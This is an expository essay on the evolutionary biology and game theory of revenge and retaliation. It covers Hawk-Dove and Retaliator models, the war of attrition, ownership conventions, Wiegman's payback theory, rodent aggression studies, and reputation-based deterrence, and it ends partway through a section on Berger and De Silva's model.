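# The evolution of revenge and of knowing when to back off

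## The puzzle of costly revenge and the concepts needed to study it

Revenge is harm that someone does to another in return for harm received. It is common and often deadly. In *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013) attribute 10 to 20 percent of homicides worldwide to the desire for revenge. Stoic and later Christian philosophers called revenge immoral or irrational, and many social scientists of the last century saw the desire for it as a sign of psychological trouble. Biologists instead look to natural selection to explain why revenge is so widespread, since many other animals also retaliate even though it is risky for the avenger.

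A herder wakes to find a goat missing. The thief has already eaten it and left the district for good. The herder could still track him down and beat him, but he would lose several days' work and risk a knife wound. If the goat was worth 2 and the lost work and risk amount to 3, he loses 2 by staying home and 5 by going. Even if the goat were alive and he got it back, he would lose 3. Many people in his position would want to go anyway.

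### Why selection ought to remove the urge

Suppose the urge to pursue is heritable and half the herders have it. Each herder suffers one theft in a lifetime, and a lifetime without theft is worth 20 on the same scale. Herders who stay at home end with 18 and pursuers with 15, so pursuers leave five offspring for every six the others leave. Pursuers fall from half the population to about 14 percent after ten generations and to under 3 percent after twenty.

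Costs and benefits are measured here in fitness, which is an individual's expected contribution of offspring, or of copies of its genes, to later generations. A bird that lays five eggs and raises two chicks that go on to breed has lower fitness than one that lays three and raises all three to breed. Relatives count too, because a bird that helps its sister raise chicks is passing on genes that the two of them share. Maynard Smith (1974) argued in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that this common scale was the main justification for applying game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to animals. Theorists who study people struggle to put money, injury and death on one scale, whereas an animal's gains and losses can all be measured by their effect on its reproductive success. The value of a resource is measured against the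 next best option, so a territory where a bird would raise five chicks is worth two chicks to it if it could raise three elsewhere.

The one weak point in the argument against the pursuers is its assumption that thieves rob both kinds of herder equally often. Each theft leaves a pursuer 5 worse off and anyone else 2 worse off. If thieves learned to rob pursuers less than two-fifths as often as other herders, the pursuers would come out ahead and the urge would spread. But a beating gives the pursuer no protection if the thief was never going to return and nobody else hears about it.

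People pay to hurt those they will not meet again. McCullough and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, who used a game in which players can pay into a shared pot that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. Fehr and Gächter moved the players to new groups after every round, so nobody could profit from reforming a freeloader. Players still spent their own money to fine the freeloaders. It is less clear how strong this tendency is outside the laboratory. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, point out that people in field studies often decline to punish. They can refuse help or walk away instead, and because the games offer few such options, they may overstate how often people punish.

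### What moves the avenger, and why the motive exists

There are two compatible explanations for why the herder went after the thief. The proximate explanation, as biologists call it, is that he was furious and wanted the man to suffer. The ultimate explanation is that this kind of fury, on average, helped his ancestors survive and reproduce. Similarly, a child eats ripe fruit because it is sweet, and sweetness is pleasant because ancestors who liked it got more energy, but the child doesn't need to know anything about energy.

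McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) apply the distinction to revenge in *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*. They argue that avengers want the pleasure of striking back and don't think about preventing the next attack, even though the capacity for that pleasure evolved for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect retaliation. In *Payback without Bookkeeping*, the philosopher Isaac Wiegman (2019) agrees that avengers don't aim at future benefits. But he doubts that they have to be seeking pleasure either, since a person plotting revenge may simply want it done, whether or not it will satisfy them.

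Brain studies offer only indirect evidence on this. Several found more activity in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in reward, in players who spent more to punish unfair partners, which the researchers took as a sign of anticipated pleasure. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (2017) found that two reward regions are larger in people who punish out of spite than in those who punish to enforce fairness. These findings don't resolve Wiegman's doubt, because reward regions are active when people want something as well as when they enjoy it.

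McCullough and colleagues argue that even if people enjoy revenge, the enjoyment is part of what needs explaining, since selection could have left us indifferent to a thief's bruises, or disgusted by them. They look for the function of revenge, in the biologist's sense of the effect that caused a mechanism to evolve. A mechanism can fail to perform its function. Their example is a driver who behaves aggressively towards a stranger who cut in and whom he will never see again. His aggression deters nothing, but the anger may come from a system that did deter people when most encounters were with neighbours.

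Researchers dispute whether the function of revenge is deterrence. Raihani and Bshary argue that punishing a rival can benefit the punisher simply by leaving the rival relatively worse off, even if the rival's behaviour doesn't change. Wiegman traces payback to contests over territory and mates that are much older than primates. The motive for revenge and its function are therefore separate questions, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

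### When a strategy is stable, and when a threat is credible

Whether a habit spreads often depends on what everyone else is doing, and this is where the herder arithmetic above is too simple. The standard tool is the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once almost everyone follows it. Write E(J, I) for the expected payoff of playing J against an opponent who plays I. Then, in Maynard Smith's definition, I is an ESS if for every alternative J either

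E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The top line covers the ordinary case. When nearly everyone plays I, a rare J meets almost only I, and it dies out if it does worse than I in those meetings. The bottom line covers ties, where J does exactly as well against I as I does. The outcome then depends on the rare meetings with a J.

For a small example, imagine birds that meet head-on in flight and must veer left or right, losing 1 if they collide and nothing otherwise. Where all the others veer right, a mutant that veers left collides with nearly every bird it meets, so veering right is an ESS. Veering left is one too, by the same reasoning. A population can settle at either, depending on where it started, and nothing guarantees that it settles at the better of two stable states when one is better. Ties, for their part, come up easily with retaliation. Where nobody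 attacks, an animal that would hit back and an animal that would run away get the same payoff, because the difference between them never shows. (The contest strategy called Retaliator, which fights only if the opponent attacks first, runs into exactly this.)

Before the goat is stolen, the herder knows that a stranger is passing through and warns him, "Steal from me and I will hunt you down." Suppose a beating would lower the thief's payoff by 4.

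| What happens | Thief | Herder |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, herder stays at home | +2 | −2 |
| Theft, herder pursues | −2 | −5 |

The herder's warning fails if the two men meet only once and both calculate. Once the goat is gone, the herder gets −2 if he stays at home and −5 if he pursues, so he stays at home. The thief can work this out in advance, so he compares +2 for stealing with 0 for leaving the goat alone, and steals. A credible threat is one that the other side has reason to believe will be carried out. The herder's threat isn't credible, because talking doesn't change the payoffs. But if he were certain to pursue despite the greater loss, and the thief knew this, the thief would be comparing −2 with 0 and the herder would keep his goat.

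Nuclear strategists faced the same problem on a larger scale. McDermott and colleagues note that a second strike cannot undo the damage of the first, so a purely rational government would have no reason to launch one, and an enemy who understood this would not fear retaliation. They think the threat is still credible because everyone recognises the desire for revenge.

Anger can make the threat credible by changing what the avenger wants. If beating the thief gave the herder satisfaction worth 4, pursuit would be worth −1 to him and staying at home −2, so he would go. *Emotions*, a chapter on behavioural economics, gives a milder example, in which a customer threatens to complain about bad service. Once anger makes complaining worth 2 to the customer and silence only 1, the company believes the threat and provides good service. However, in *Hold-Up*, a study of business partners who can exploit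 each other's investments, Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2013) found that revenge became a credible threat only when the investor had the right to control the proceeds.

But satisfaction doesn't change the herder's fitness payoff. If he pursues in anger he is still at −5, and if the thief steals anyway, the anger has only left him worse off. According to Collins's (2012) summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank, an economist, argues that anger commits people in advance to acts that will be against their interests when the time comes, and that it benefits them by preventing cheating.

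When the same individuals meet repeatedly, retaliation can be worthwhile even without anger. A repeated game is one that the same individuals play more than once, so that each can base a move on what the other did before. Suppose the thief is a neighbour who can take a goat every season, and both men expect to live side by side for about ten seasons without knowing which will be the last. A herder who never responds loses about 20. If he goes after the neighbour once, after the first theft, and the thefts stop, he loses 5. At that point, going after the neighbour loses him 3 but saves nine more goats worth 18. A herder who felt no anger and considered only his own gains and losses would therefore do the same, so the threat is credible.

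The beating stops the thefts only if the neighbour connects it with the goat and concludes that the herder would retaliate again. McCullough and colleagues stress that the neighbour need not conclude this, since a person can be vengeful one year and not the next. Onlookers may also expect the herder to retaliate again, in which case one beating gives the herder a reputation that protects against people who have never stolen anything.

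### Retaliation, punishment and revenge

Writers on the subject use these three words with overlapping meanings, which causes some of their disagreements. Retaliation is the broadest term and means harming another in response to harm received, whatever the motive, and whether done in fury or calmly.

The biologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker gave the usual definition of punishment in 1995, which Raihani and Bshary set out in three steps. An individual cheats, lowering a partner's payoff. The victim accepts a temporary loss in order to lower the cheat's payoff. The cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the victim, who ends up better off. A herder who beats a thief he will never meet again is not punishing him in this sense, because the herder won't benefit from any change in the thief's behaviour. The third step is also hard to check in animals. *Optimizing the social utility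 of judicial punishment* (2022) reports that some researchers prefer the word "harassment", since the target often gives way on the spot without any clear sign of a lasting change.

Older definitions of revenge are based on motive. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom McCullough and colleagues quote, says avengers try to make others suffer, at some cost or risk to themselves, "because they have made one suffer". McCullough and colleagues instead define revenge by its function. In their definition, revenge imposes costs on a specific target, or withholds benefits from it, in response to a harm or a withheld benefit, and it comes from a cognitive system selected for deterrence. The aggressive driver's behavior counts as revenge even though it deters nobody. A judge's sentence does not count, and neither does avoiding an aggressor just to stay safe.

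The functional definition is precise, but it makes "revenge evolved because it deters" true by definition, since only a system selected for deterrence can produce revenge. A researcher who suspects another function would have to say that people never take revenge. Wiegman adds that McCullough and colleagues' version requires the avenger to tell intended harm from accidental harm, which would rule out revenge in most animals before anyone had studied them. This report therefore uses "revenge" to mean retaliation that comes from a revenge drive, an evolved motive to harm whoever has harmed you or yours, felt as an end in itself. It uses "punishment" in Clutton-Brock and Parker's sense and leaves open whether the drive evolved for deterrence.

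Spite, unlike revenge, needs no prior offence. In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello gave captive chimpanzees a way to knock food away from another chimpanzee. They did not use it just because the other was better off, but they did use it against one that had stolen their food. This is good evidence that they respond to the theft and not merely to the loss, though it doesn't show what purpose, if any, the retaliation served.

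### What favours hitting back, and what favours holding back

Retaliation can prevent further attacks, whether by the original aggressor or by others who hear of it, and bringing a rival down may restore the victim's standing. But the avenger's possible losses go beyond the herder's 3. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) lists the time and energy spent, the risks of injury and of retaliation in turn, and the loss of relationships with the target and with onlookers. Raihani and Bshary find that people punished in experiments often strike back, and that some cooperate less afterwards.

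The loss of the relationship can outweigh everything else. Suppose the neighbour who steals a goat each season also lends the herder a bull, worth 3 a season, and would stop lending it after a beating. Over the nine remaining seasons, the herder would lose 18 by putting up with the thefts, but 30 by beating the neighbour, 3 from the beating itself and 27 from losing the bull. The herder should therefore put up with the thefts. McCullough and colleagues think this problem arose often enough for selection to produce a second system, one for forgiveness, which holds revenge back when the relationship is worth keeping.

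Power also affects whether animals punish. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* (2017) found that mothers sharing a nest did not punish partners who left the nursing to them, and suggests that punishment evolves more easily where one animal clearly dominates and need not fear retaliation. Most animals that punish are the dominant members of their groups, which have the least to fear from the target and the most to gain from its good behaviour.

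## Retaliation in contests over a resource

The herder had already lost his goat, but two stags competing for the same hinds, or two birds for the same nest site, are competing for something either could still win. Either animal could fight to the death for it, but few do. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) describes male snakes that wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer that crash antlers but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The Arabian oryx's horns point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

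Maynard Smith and Price proposed that this restraint persists because animals that bite do badly when their opponents bite back. Biologists had usually explained it by the good of the species, since all-out fighting would injure too many of its members. But selection acts mostly on individuals, so if opponents didn't retaliate, a snake that bit while its rivals only wrestled would win more mates, and biting would spread even if it harmed the species.

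Maynard Smith recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the idea was Price's. He devised a simpler game to check it. He was in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when people were talking about hawks and doves, and he named the game after them.

### Hawks and Doves

Two equally strong animals compete for a prize worth 2 points, and an injured animal loses 4. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until its opponent runs away or one of them is injured. A Dove only displays (threatens without touching) and runs away if its opponent attacks.

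When two Hawks meet, one gains 2 and the other loses 4, so a Hawk averages −1 in such fights. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the resource unhurt, and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves display until one gives up, and since each wins half the time, each averages 1.

| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Among Doves, a lone Hawk gets 2 from every contest while the others average 1, so Hawks spread. Among Hawks, a lone Dove gets 0 while the others average −1, so Doves spread. The population settles in between. As a reviewer of one of Maynard Smith's books explained in the London Review of Books, a strategy that did better than the other would still be increasing, so in a stable mixture the two must do equally well. If Hawks make up a share p of the population, the averages are

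Hawk: −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p

Dove: 1 − p

and they are equal when p is one half. The mixture corrects itself. At 60 percent Hawks, a Hawk averages 0.2 and a Dove 0.4, so Hawks decline. At 40 percent, a Hawk averages 0.8 and a Dove 0.6, so Hawks increase.

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, give the general rule that the stable share of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury. If the prize is worth more than that loss, every animal should attack. When the stable share is half, a population of identical animals that each attack in half their contests is just as stable as a mixture of two kinds of animal.

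So Hawks don't take over, but they remain common. A quarter of all contests are between two Hawks and end in an injury, and the average payoff is 0.5, half what it would be in a population of Doves. Real snakes are more restrained than this model predicts.

### Adding a Retaliator

A Retaliator displays if its opponent displays and fights back if its opponent attacks. It therefore does as well as a Dove would against Doves, and as badly as a Hawk would against Hawks.

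| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove | against a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In a population of Retaliators, nobody attacks and the average payoff is 1. A rare Hawk averages −1 because every opponent fights back, so it dies out. The animals fight gently because each would fight hard if attacked, and this explanation doesn't require them to act for the good of the species.

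Retaliator is not strictly an ESS, because selection does not remove Doves from a population of Retaliators. A Dove among Retaliators averages 1, the same as a Retaliator does, because no Retaliator attacks first. The second line of the ESS definition breaks such ties by comparing how well the two strategies do against Doves, but a Retaliator and a Dove each get 1 there too. The number of Doves can therefore drift up or down by chance.

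Suppose Doves have drifted up to a share d of the population and the rest are Retaliators. A Hawk that now appears gets 2 from each Dove and −1 from each Retaliator, for an average of 2d − (1 − d) = 3d − 1. The residents average 1, so the Hawk does better when d is more than two thirds. At 60 percent Doves it averages 0.8 and fails, and at 70 percent it averages 1.1 and spreads.

Besides chance, selection also moves the population in that direction. Whenever a few Hawks appear by mutation, a Retaliator that meets one averages −1, while a Dove loses nothing. Retaliators keep the Hawks out by fighting them, and Doves benefit without fighting. Once Hawks have become established, Retaliators disappear. In the resulting half-and-half mixture of Hawks and Doves, a Retaliator would average 0, while Hawks and Doves each average 0.5.

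A population of Retaliators is more stable if they gain even a little from Doves. Suppose that a Retaliator occasionally escalates against an opponent that only displays, so that it averages 1.1 against a Dove and leaves the Dove 0.9. A Dove among Retaliators now does worse than they do, and Retaliator becomes a true ESS. But the half-and-half mixture of Hawks and Doves is also stable, because a lone Retaliator in it would average only 0.05. Which of these two states a species reaches depends on its starting mix of strategies.

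### The 1973 simulation and its corrections

The original game had more strategies and no simple payoffs. Maynard Smith and Price simulated it on a computer as a series of alternating moves. On each move an animal could use a harmless tactic, use a dangerous one, or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which ended the fight. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury, and lost 2 for each scratch. An uninjured animal also gained up to 20 points for the time saved by a short contest. No animal remembered earlier contests, and all were equally good fighters.

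They programmed five strategies:

- Mouse, which corresponds to Dove, never uses dangerous tactics and leaves as soon as its opponent does.
- Hawk always uses them.
- Bully starts with them and uses them against an opponent that fights harmlessly, but backs down if the opponent hits back and leaves if it does so again.
- Retaliator fights harmlessly unless its opponent turns dangerous, and then answers in kind.
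- Prober-Retaliator does the same, except that on about one move in twenty it tries a dangerous attack. It carries on if the opponent doesn't answer and goes back to harmless fighting if it does.

Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. Each row below gives the average payoff to one strategy.

| Payoff to | vs Hawk | vs Mouse | vs Retaliator | vs Bully | vs Prober-Retaliator |
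|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 80.0 | −18.1 | 74.6 | −18.9 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 23.1 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 41.5 | 11.2 |
| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 59.4 | 21.9 |

A strategy can hold a population only if no other strategy in its column of the payoff table averages more than it does. Among Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5 while a Mouse gets 19.5 and a Bully 4.9, so Hawks lose ground to both. Among Retaliators, no strategy beats the Retaliators' own average of 29.0, and Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS. They noted that Mouse did equally well, but by the full definition later in the same paper, that tie should have counted against Retaliator.

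Probing offers some protection against Mice. A Mouse gets 17.2 against a Prober-Retaliator, while a Retaliator gets 23.1, so Mice do worse than Retaliators where animals probe one another. But probing is an advantage only if there are enough Mice to exploit. With 5 percent Mice among Retaliators, a Prober-Retaliator averages 28.4, compared with 29.0 for a Retaliator. With 10 percent, it averages 29.9. Maynard Smith and Price put the threshold at 7 percent. They thought real populations would always contain some Mice, since young, old and sick animals have to behave that way whatever their genes.

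The result depends on how dangerous the weapons are and on an animal's chances of breeding later. When a single dangerous move injures the opponent 90 percent of the time, whoever strikes first usually wins and Hawk becomes an ESS. Hawk is also an ESS if retreating unhurt is as bad as being injured, which would be true for a male that gets only one chance to mate.

Maynard Smith and Parker reported a more serious correction from Gale and Eaves (1975), who found that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also stable. With the 1973 payoffs, Hawks and Bullies both average 20.4 when the population is about 58 percent Hawks and 42 percent Bullies. In this mixture a Mouse gets 19.5, a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4, so none of them can invade. Every animal is worse off than in a population of Retaliators, where the average is 29.0, but no single animal can do better by starting to retaliate,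 because most of the opponents it would stand up to are Hawks, which do not back down.

Maynard Smith also corrected the claim about Retaliator in his 1982 book, *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. By then mathematicians had begun to model how the population changes over time, with each strategy growing in proportion to its advantage over the average. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues used a simplified payoff table in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (1981) and found that Retaliators take over as long as the prize is worth more than the time lost in displaying. Mice can then drift in until the other strategies can invade, and the cycle may begin again. When the prize is worth less than the time, the population settles into a mixture of Bullies and Retaliators, because a Bully gives up quickly. The mathematician Zeeman reported in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* that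 small changes to the payoffs that make Retaliator properly stable also make the mixture of Hawks and Bullies stable.

Huttegger and Zollman warn in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that an ESS calculation shows that rare mutants cannot invade a population, but not that evolution is likely to produce that population. Models of retaliation are a good example. They make a good case that retaliation can keep fights mild, but they are much weaker evidence that it must evolve, because a retaliator that is rare among Hawks gets hurt.

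### The war of attrition

Many contests carry little risk of injury. Two birds may sing at each other, or two fish spread their fins, until one leaves and the other gets the resource. Maynard Smith analysed this kind of contest, now known as the war of attrition, in his 1974 paper. Both animals spend time and energy until the contest ends, and each chooses only how much to spend before leaving.

No fixed limit on what an animal will spend in a contest is stable. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and every animal will spend up to 1. When two of them meet, they reach their limit together and each wins half the time, so each gains 1 on average, spends 1, and nets 0. An animal that will spend slightly more wins every contest and nets about 1, so it spreads. If every animal will spend 3, each nets −2 on average, and an animal that leaves at once does better with 0.

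What is stable is to be unpredictable in a particular way. Picture an animal in the middle of a contest that could stay a little longer for a further cost of 0.1. If there is a 5 percent chance that its opponent leaves in that time, staying is worth 5 percent of 2, or 0.1, and exactly covers the cost. If opponents left more readily than this, it would pay everyone to stay, and if they left less readily it would pay everyone to go. What the animal has already spent makes no difference, because it can't get that back, so the same reasoning applies at every moment. In the stable population animals therefore give up at a constant rate, and for a prize of value v the amounts x that they are prepared to pay follow the distribution

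p(x) = (1/v) e^(−x/v).

With a prize worth 2, half the animals would leave before their losses reached 1.4, but 37 percent would go on past 2, more than the prize is worth. The average limit for all the animals is exactly 2.

The expected payoff of these contests is zero, because an animal that leaves immediately gets 0 and every level of persistence must do equally well in the stable population. Each contestant uses up 1 on average, so together they use up the prize's full value of 2. They gain nothing on average by having met, but they don't starve, because the prize's value is only what winning adds to the next best option. Maynard Smith noted that the group would do best if its members gave up after a very short random time.

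A 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish by M. J. A. Simpson provided limited but encouraging evidence for a model in which an animal gives no sign of when it will quit. Contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved much alike until close to the end.

### Why the owner keeps it

Rational contestants would avoid the waste by tossing a coin. Animals can't do that, but they can use a difference they can both see, such as which of them got there first. If the latecomer always leaves at once, neither wastes anything, and an animal that gets there first in half its contests averages a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

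Latecomers will follow the rule of yielding to owners only if owners would fight for the resource. Suppose the resource is worth 2 and owners will accept losses of up to 3 to keep it. An animal that follows the rule gets 2 as an owner and nothing as a latecomer, so it averages 1 if it is in each role equally often. A mutant that ignores the rule and always accepts losses of up to 1 also gets 2 as an owner, but it loses 1 as a latecomer, so it averages 0.5. A mutant that always accepts losses of up to 4 outlasts the owner when it is a latecomer, but it loses 3 to win 2, so it also averages 0.5. If owners would accept losses of only up to 1, this second mutant would gain a net 1 as a latecomer and average 1.5, and the rule would collapse. For the rule to last, owners must be willing to lose more than the resource is worth.

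The same rule works in Hawk-Dove. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a strategy of attacking as owner and retreating as latecomer, which biologists later called Bourgeois. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, two such animals average 1 each, while a Hawk or a Dove among them averages only 0.5. Because these payoffs are not tied, neither Hawks nor Doves can spread by neutral drift. Once animals can tell who the owner is, the half-and-half mixture of Hawks and Doves is no longer stable.

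In theory, a rule that the latecomer attacks and the owner leaves is as stable as one that lets the owner win, yet it is rare in nature. One likely reason is that owners usually have more to lose, because they have already explored the place, built a nest or settled boundaries with the neighbours. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a population that at first ignored this difference would evolve towards letting owners win.

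The clearest example in Maynard Smith's paper is from hamadryas baboons, whose males often fight over females. Hans Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for fifteen minutes while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, that male avoided a fight and left the female with the first. Kummer later repeated the test with another female and swapped the males' roles, and again the male who had been there first kept her. Since each male gave way in turn, strength cannot explain the result. People behave in a broadly similar way. Wiegman cites a 2011 experiment by DeScioli and Wilson in which volunteers competed for territory through figures on a screen. Intruders sometimes won, but owners tended to persist for longer, in some cases even when their figures were smaller and weaker.

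Grafen (1987) made the main objection to this account in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*. If only territory holders can breed, and territories last a long time and are rarely vacant, a latecomer that respects ownership will probably never breed. It would lose almost nothing even by dying in a fight, so it should attack. Grafen called this the desperado effect. The ownership rule still holds for small or short-lived prizes, such as the patches of sunlight that speckled wood butterflies occupy for a few hours, but the effect undermines it where ownership matters most.

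Grafen also offered a reason why owners still seem to win nearly every time. An animal without a territory must visit many to find one that is empty or has a weak owner, and it leaves quickly when it finds a strong one. An observer will count dozens of these visits as wins for the owner and see perhaps one real fight. Owners may win the real fights simply because they are better fighters, which is how they came to be owners.

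### Wiegman's theory of payback

An owner who loses 3 to defend something worth 2 acts much like an avenger. Wiegman argues that the motives behind revenge, such as anger and vengefulness, first evolved to make animals enforce the ownership rule.

Wiegman's version of the rule differs slightly from the one above. A challenged owner draws its limit at random from the same distribution as in the ordinary war of attrition, instead of fighting up to a fixed limit. Theorists call this the reserve strategy, since it stays hidden as long as everyone respects ownership. A challenger who never gives up will then lose 2 on average in winning a prize worth 2, so it gains nothing by breaking the rule. Wiegman sees this as the most primitive form of payback, in which the challenger's average loss matches the value of what it tried to take.

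He then argues that the willingness to fight must be inborn. If owners had to learn from experience that fighting benefits them, a challenger could take territories from inexperienced owners without resistance until most of them had learned. The rule holds only if owners fight the first time they are challenged, without working out whether that particular fight is worth it. This makes their willingness to fight much like the revenge drive.

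The most contentious step is Wiegman's claim that the function of fighting is to stop rule-breaking strategies from spreading through the population, not to protect the individual who fights. He asks us to imagine a population with the opposite rule, in which latecomers win. Latecomers there would need the same readiness to fight, but nobody would say that they were protecting their property. He concludes that the function common to both cases is to enforce whatever rule the population has. But in both populations, the animal that fights also gets the resource if its opponent gives way. Selection could favour fighting for that reason alone, and protection of the rule would then be a by-product.

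The reserve strategy shares Retaliator's weakness. If everyone respects ownership, no owner ever has to fight, so owners that would fight and owners that would give in do equally well, and the willingness to fight can be lost through drift. Wiegman's answer draws on a 2002 model by Haccou and Glaizot in which animals sometimes mistake who the owner is. These mistakes cause occasional fights, which keep the willingness to fight under selection.

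One attraction of the theory is that it doesn't require the animal to think much. A rat can enforce ownership just by reacting to the smell of a strange male in its territory. It doesn't need to judge intentions, as it would if anger evolved to make others value its welfare more highly. Wiegman suggests that the trigger may simply be a thwarted expectation, which could explain why toddlers get angry when they lose something they had found, and why people kick vending machines.

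### The rats that go on attacking

Wiegman's main evidence comes from rodents. When a strange male enters a male rat's territory, the resident tries to bite the intruder's back, and the intruder tries to get away or, if it can't, to keep its back out of reach. Rats that have never fought before do this too, so they can't have learned from earlier fights that it is beneficial. If the intruder can't escape, its defensive postures do not stop the attack. In one study of female golden hamsters, the attacks continued for almost an hour while the intruder remained in the resident's cage.

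Wiegman doubts that deterrence is a good explanation for why a resident rat keeps biting an intruder that has turned defensive. A rat that has lost one fight is more likely to give way in the next, so a defensive intruder is already unlikely to cause trouble again. Each further bite takes effort and seems to bring the resident very little benefit.

The cage may account for much of this. A wild intruder that gives up runs away, which ends the attack. A caged intruder can adopt every defensive posture and still be in the resident's territory. A resident that stopped attacking at the first such posture might end up sharing its territory with an intruder that had only crouched. Wiegman quotes Paul Leyhausen's observations of cats in support of his own view, but they fit this explanation equally well. Leyhausen found that an attacking cat stops only when its target is out of reach or when the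 danger of a counter-attack is too great.

The war of attrition does not explain the long attacks any better. In that model a contest ends when one side gives up, and the reserve strategy only sets how long an owner will continue against an opponent that has not given up. If the cornered hamster has given up, the owner has no reason to continue. If its staying there means it has not, an owner trying to deter it would also continue. Wiegman does not regard the evidence as decisive. He accepts that evolved motives need not be perfectly suited to their function, and that this motive may have come to serve deterrence later. He does have good evidence from the rodents for a narrower claim, that an animal can attack at some disadvantage to itself without having experienced the benefits and without keeping track of who has wronged it.

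An experiment that gave the intruder an exit could help separate the two explanations. If the resident let the intruder go as soon as it left the territory, the hour of biting would seem to result from the cage. Researchers could also vary how long the attack continued after the intruder turned defensive and measure how soon the intruder came back. Deterrence requires the intruder to learn from the attack, whereas enforcement of ownership, as Wiegman describes it, works even if the intruder learns nothing. If the extra biting serves to deter, intruders that received more of it should stay away longer.

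## How a reputation for hitting back deters attack

When a resident rat bites an intruder, the intruder learns what that rat does to intruders, but the other rats nearby do not. Likewise, a herder who beats a thief gives him a reason not to come back, but deters other thieves only if they hear about it.

Offenders often fail to reform after retaliation. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* notes that experiments seldom find people cooperating more with someone who has punished them. If retaliation still benefits the avenger, the benefit has to come from its effect on onlookers. Say a herder loses 3 by chasing a thief who has left for good. If the news stops two neighbours who would each have taken a goat worth 2, he saves 4 and is 1 ahead.

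An offender learns directly that his victim hits back, but onlookers have to make some effort to find out. Berger and De Silva (2021) modeled this effort in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* and found that it changes the results a great deal.

### Taking, yielding and fighting

A passer-by, the challenger, comes across an owner who has something worth v. If he respects the owner's property, he gets nothing and the owner keeps it. If he takes it and the owner yields, it changes hands. If the owner fights, each has an even chance of ending up with it, but the injuries outweigh that chance and both end up with −c on average. With a goat worth 2 and a fight that leaves each side at −3, the payoffs are these:

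| What happens | Challenger | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger respects | 0 | 2 |
| Challenger takes, owner yields | 2 | 0 |
| Challenger takes, owner fights | −3 | −3 |

If they meet only once, the owner has no credible threat, since after the taking he gets 0 by yielding and −3 by fighting.

Now suppose the challenger knows that this owner fights in a share Q of such cases. Taking gives him v with probability 1 − Q and −c with probability Q, so on average he gets

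(1 − Q)v − Qc,

which is zero when

Q* = v/(v + c).

With the goat, a taker's expected gain is 2 − 5Q, which falls to zero at Q* = 0.4. He gains 0.5 on average against an owner who fights 30 percent of the time and loses 0.5 against one who fights half the time. An owner can therefore deter takers without fighting every time, and the more damaging fights are, the less often he needs to fight. If a fight left each side at −8, Q* would fall to 0.2.

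As with the herders who pursued thieves, owners who fight do better than those who yield only if challengers take from fighters less than two-fifths as often as from yielders. This can happen only if challengers can tell the two apart and treat them differently.

### Why only "take and yield" is stable

In the model, a challenger can give up a small amount of payoff, a, to learn whether an owner has a reputation for being tough or weak. Berger and De Silva think a is usually small in communities of moderate size, where joining in the gossip is often enough to learn this. Suppose a is 0.2. Some challengers always take, some always respect ownership, and some check the reputation and take only from weak owners. Owners can fight with any probability from 0 to 1.

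In a population where every challenger takes and every owner yields, a taker gets 2. A checker gets 1.8, because he loses 0.2 finding out that the owner is weak and then takes anyway. A respecter gets 0. An owner who fights gets −3, while one who yields gets 0. Anyone who behaves differently from the rest does worse, so this state is an ESS.

No state with deterrence passes the same test. Suppose all challengers check and all owners would fight. Every checker finds that the owner would fight and leaves the goat alone, ending with −0.2 because checking lowers his payoff by 0.2. Someone who respects without checking ends with 0, so the checkers die out, and they would do so even if checking lowered the payoff by only a thousandth as much. Once only respecters remain, nobody takes anything from the owners, so the number of yielders can drift upwards, as Doves do among Retaliators. When 70 percent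 of owners yield, a taker averages 0.5, more than a respecter's 0, and deterrence can collapse.

### Checkers as a catalyst

Berger and De Silva also worked out how populations change from different starting points, assuming that individuals occasionally switch to whichever strategy does best at that moment. The outcome depends on what checkers can see.

In the simpler version, challengers see only whether the owner fought or yielded the last time someone took from him. He counts as tough if he fought and weak if he yielded, and his reputation doesn't change while challengers leave him alone. An owner then always does best by either fighting every time or never fighting. Fighting is better if checkers outnumber unconditional takers by more than c to v, which is 3 to 2 in the example.

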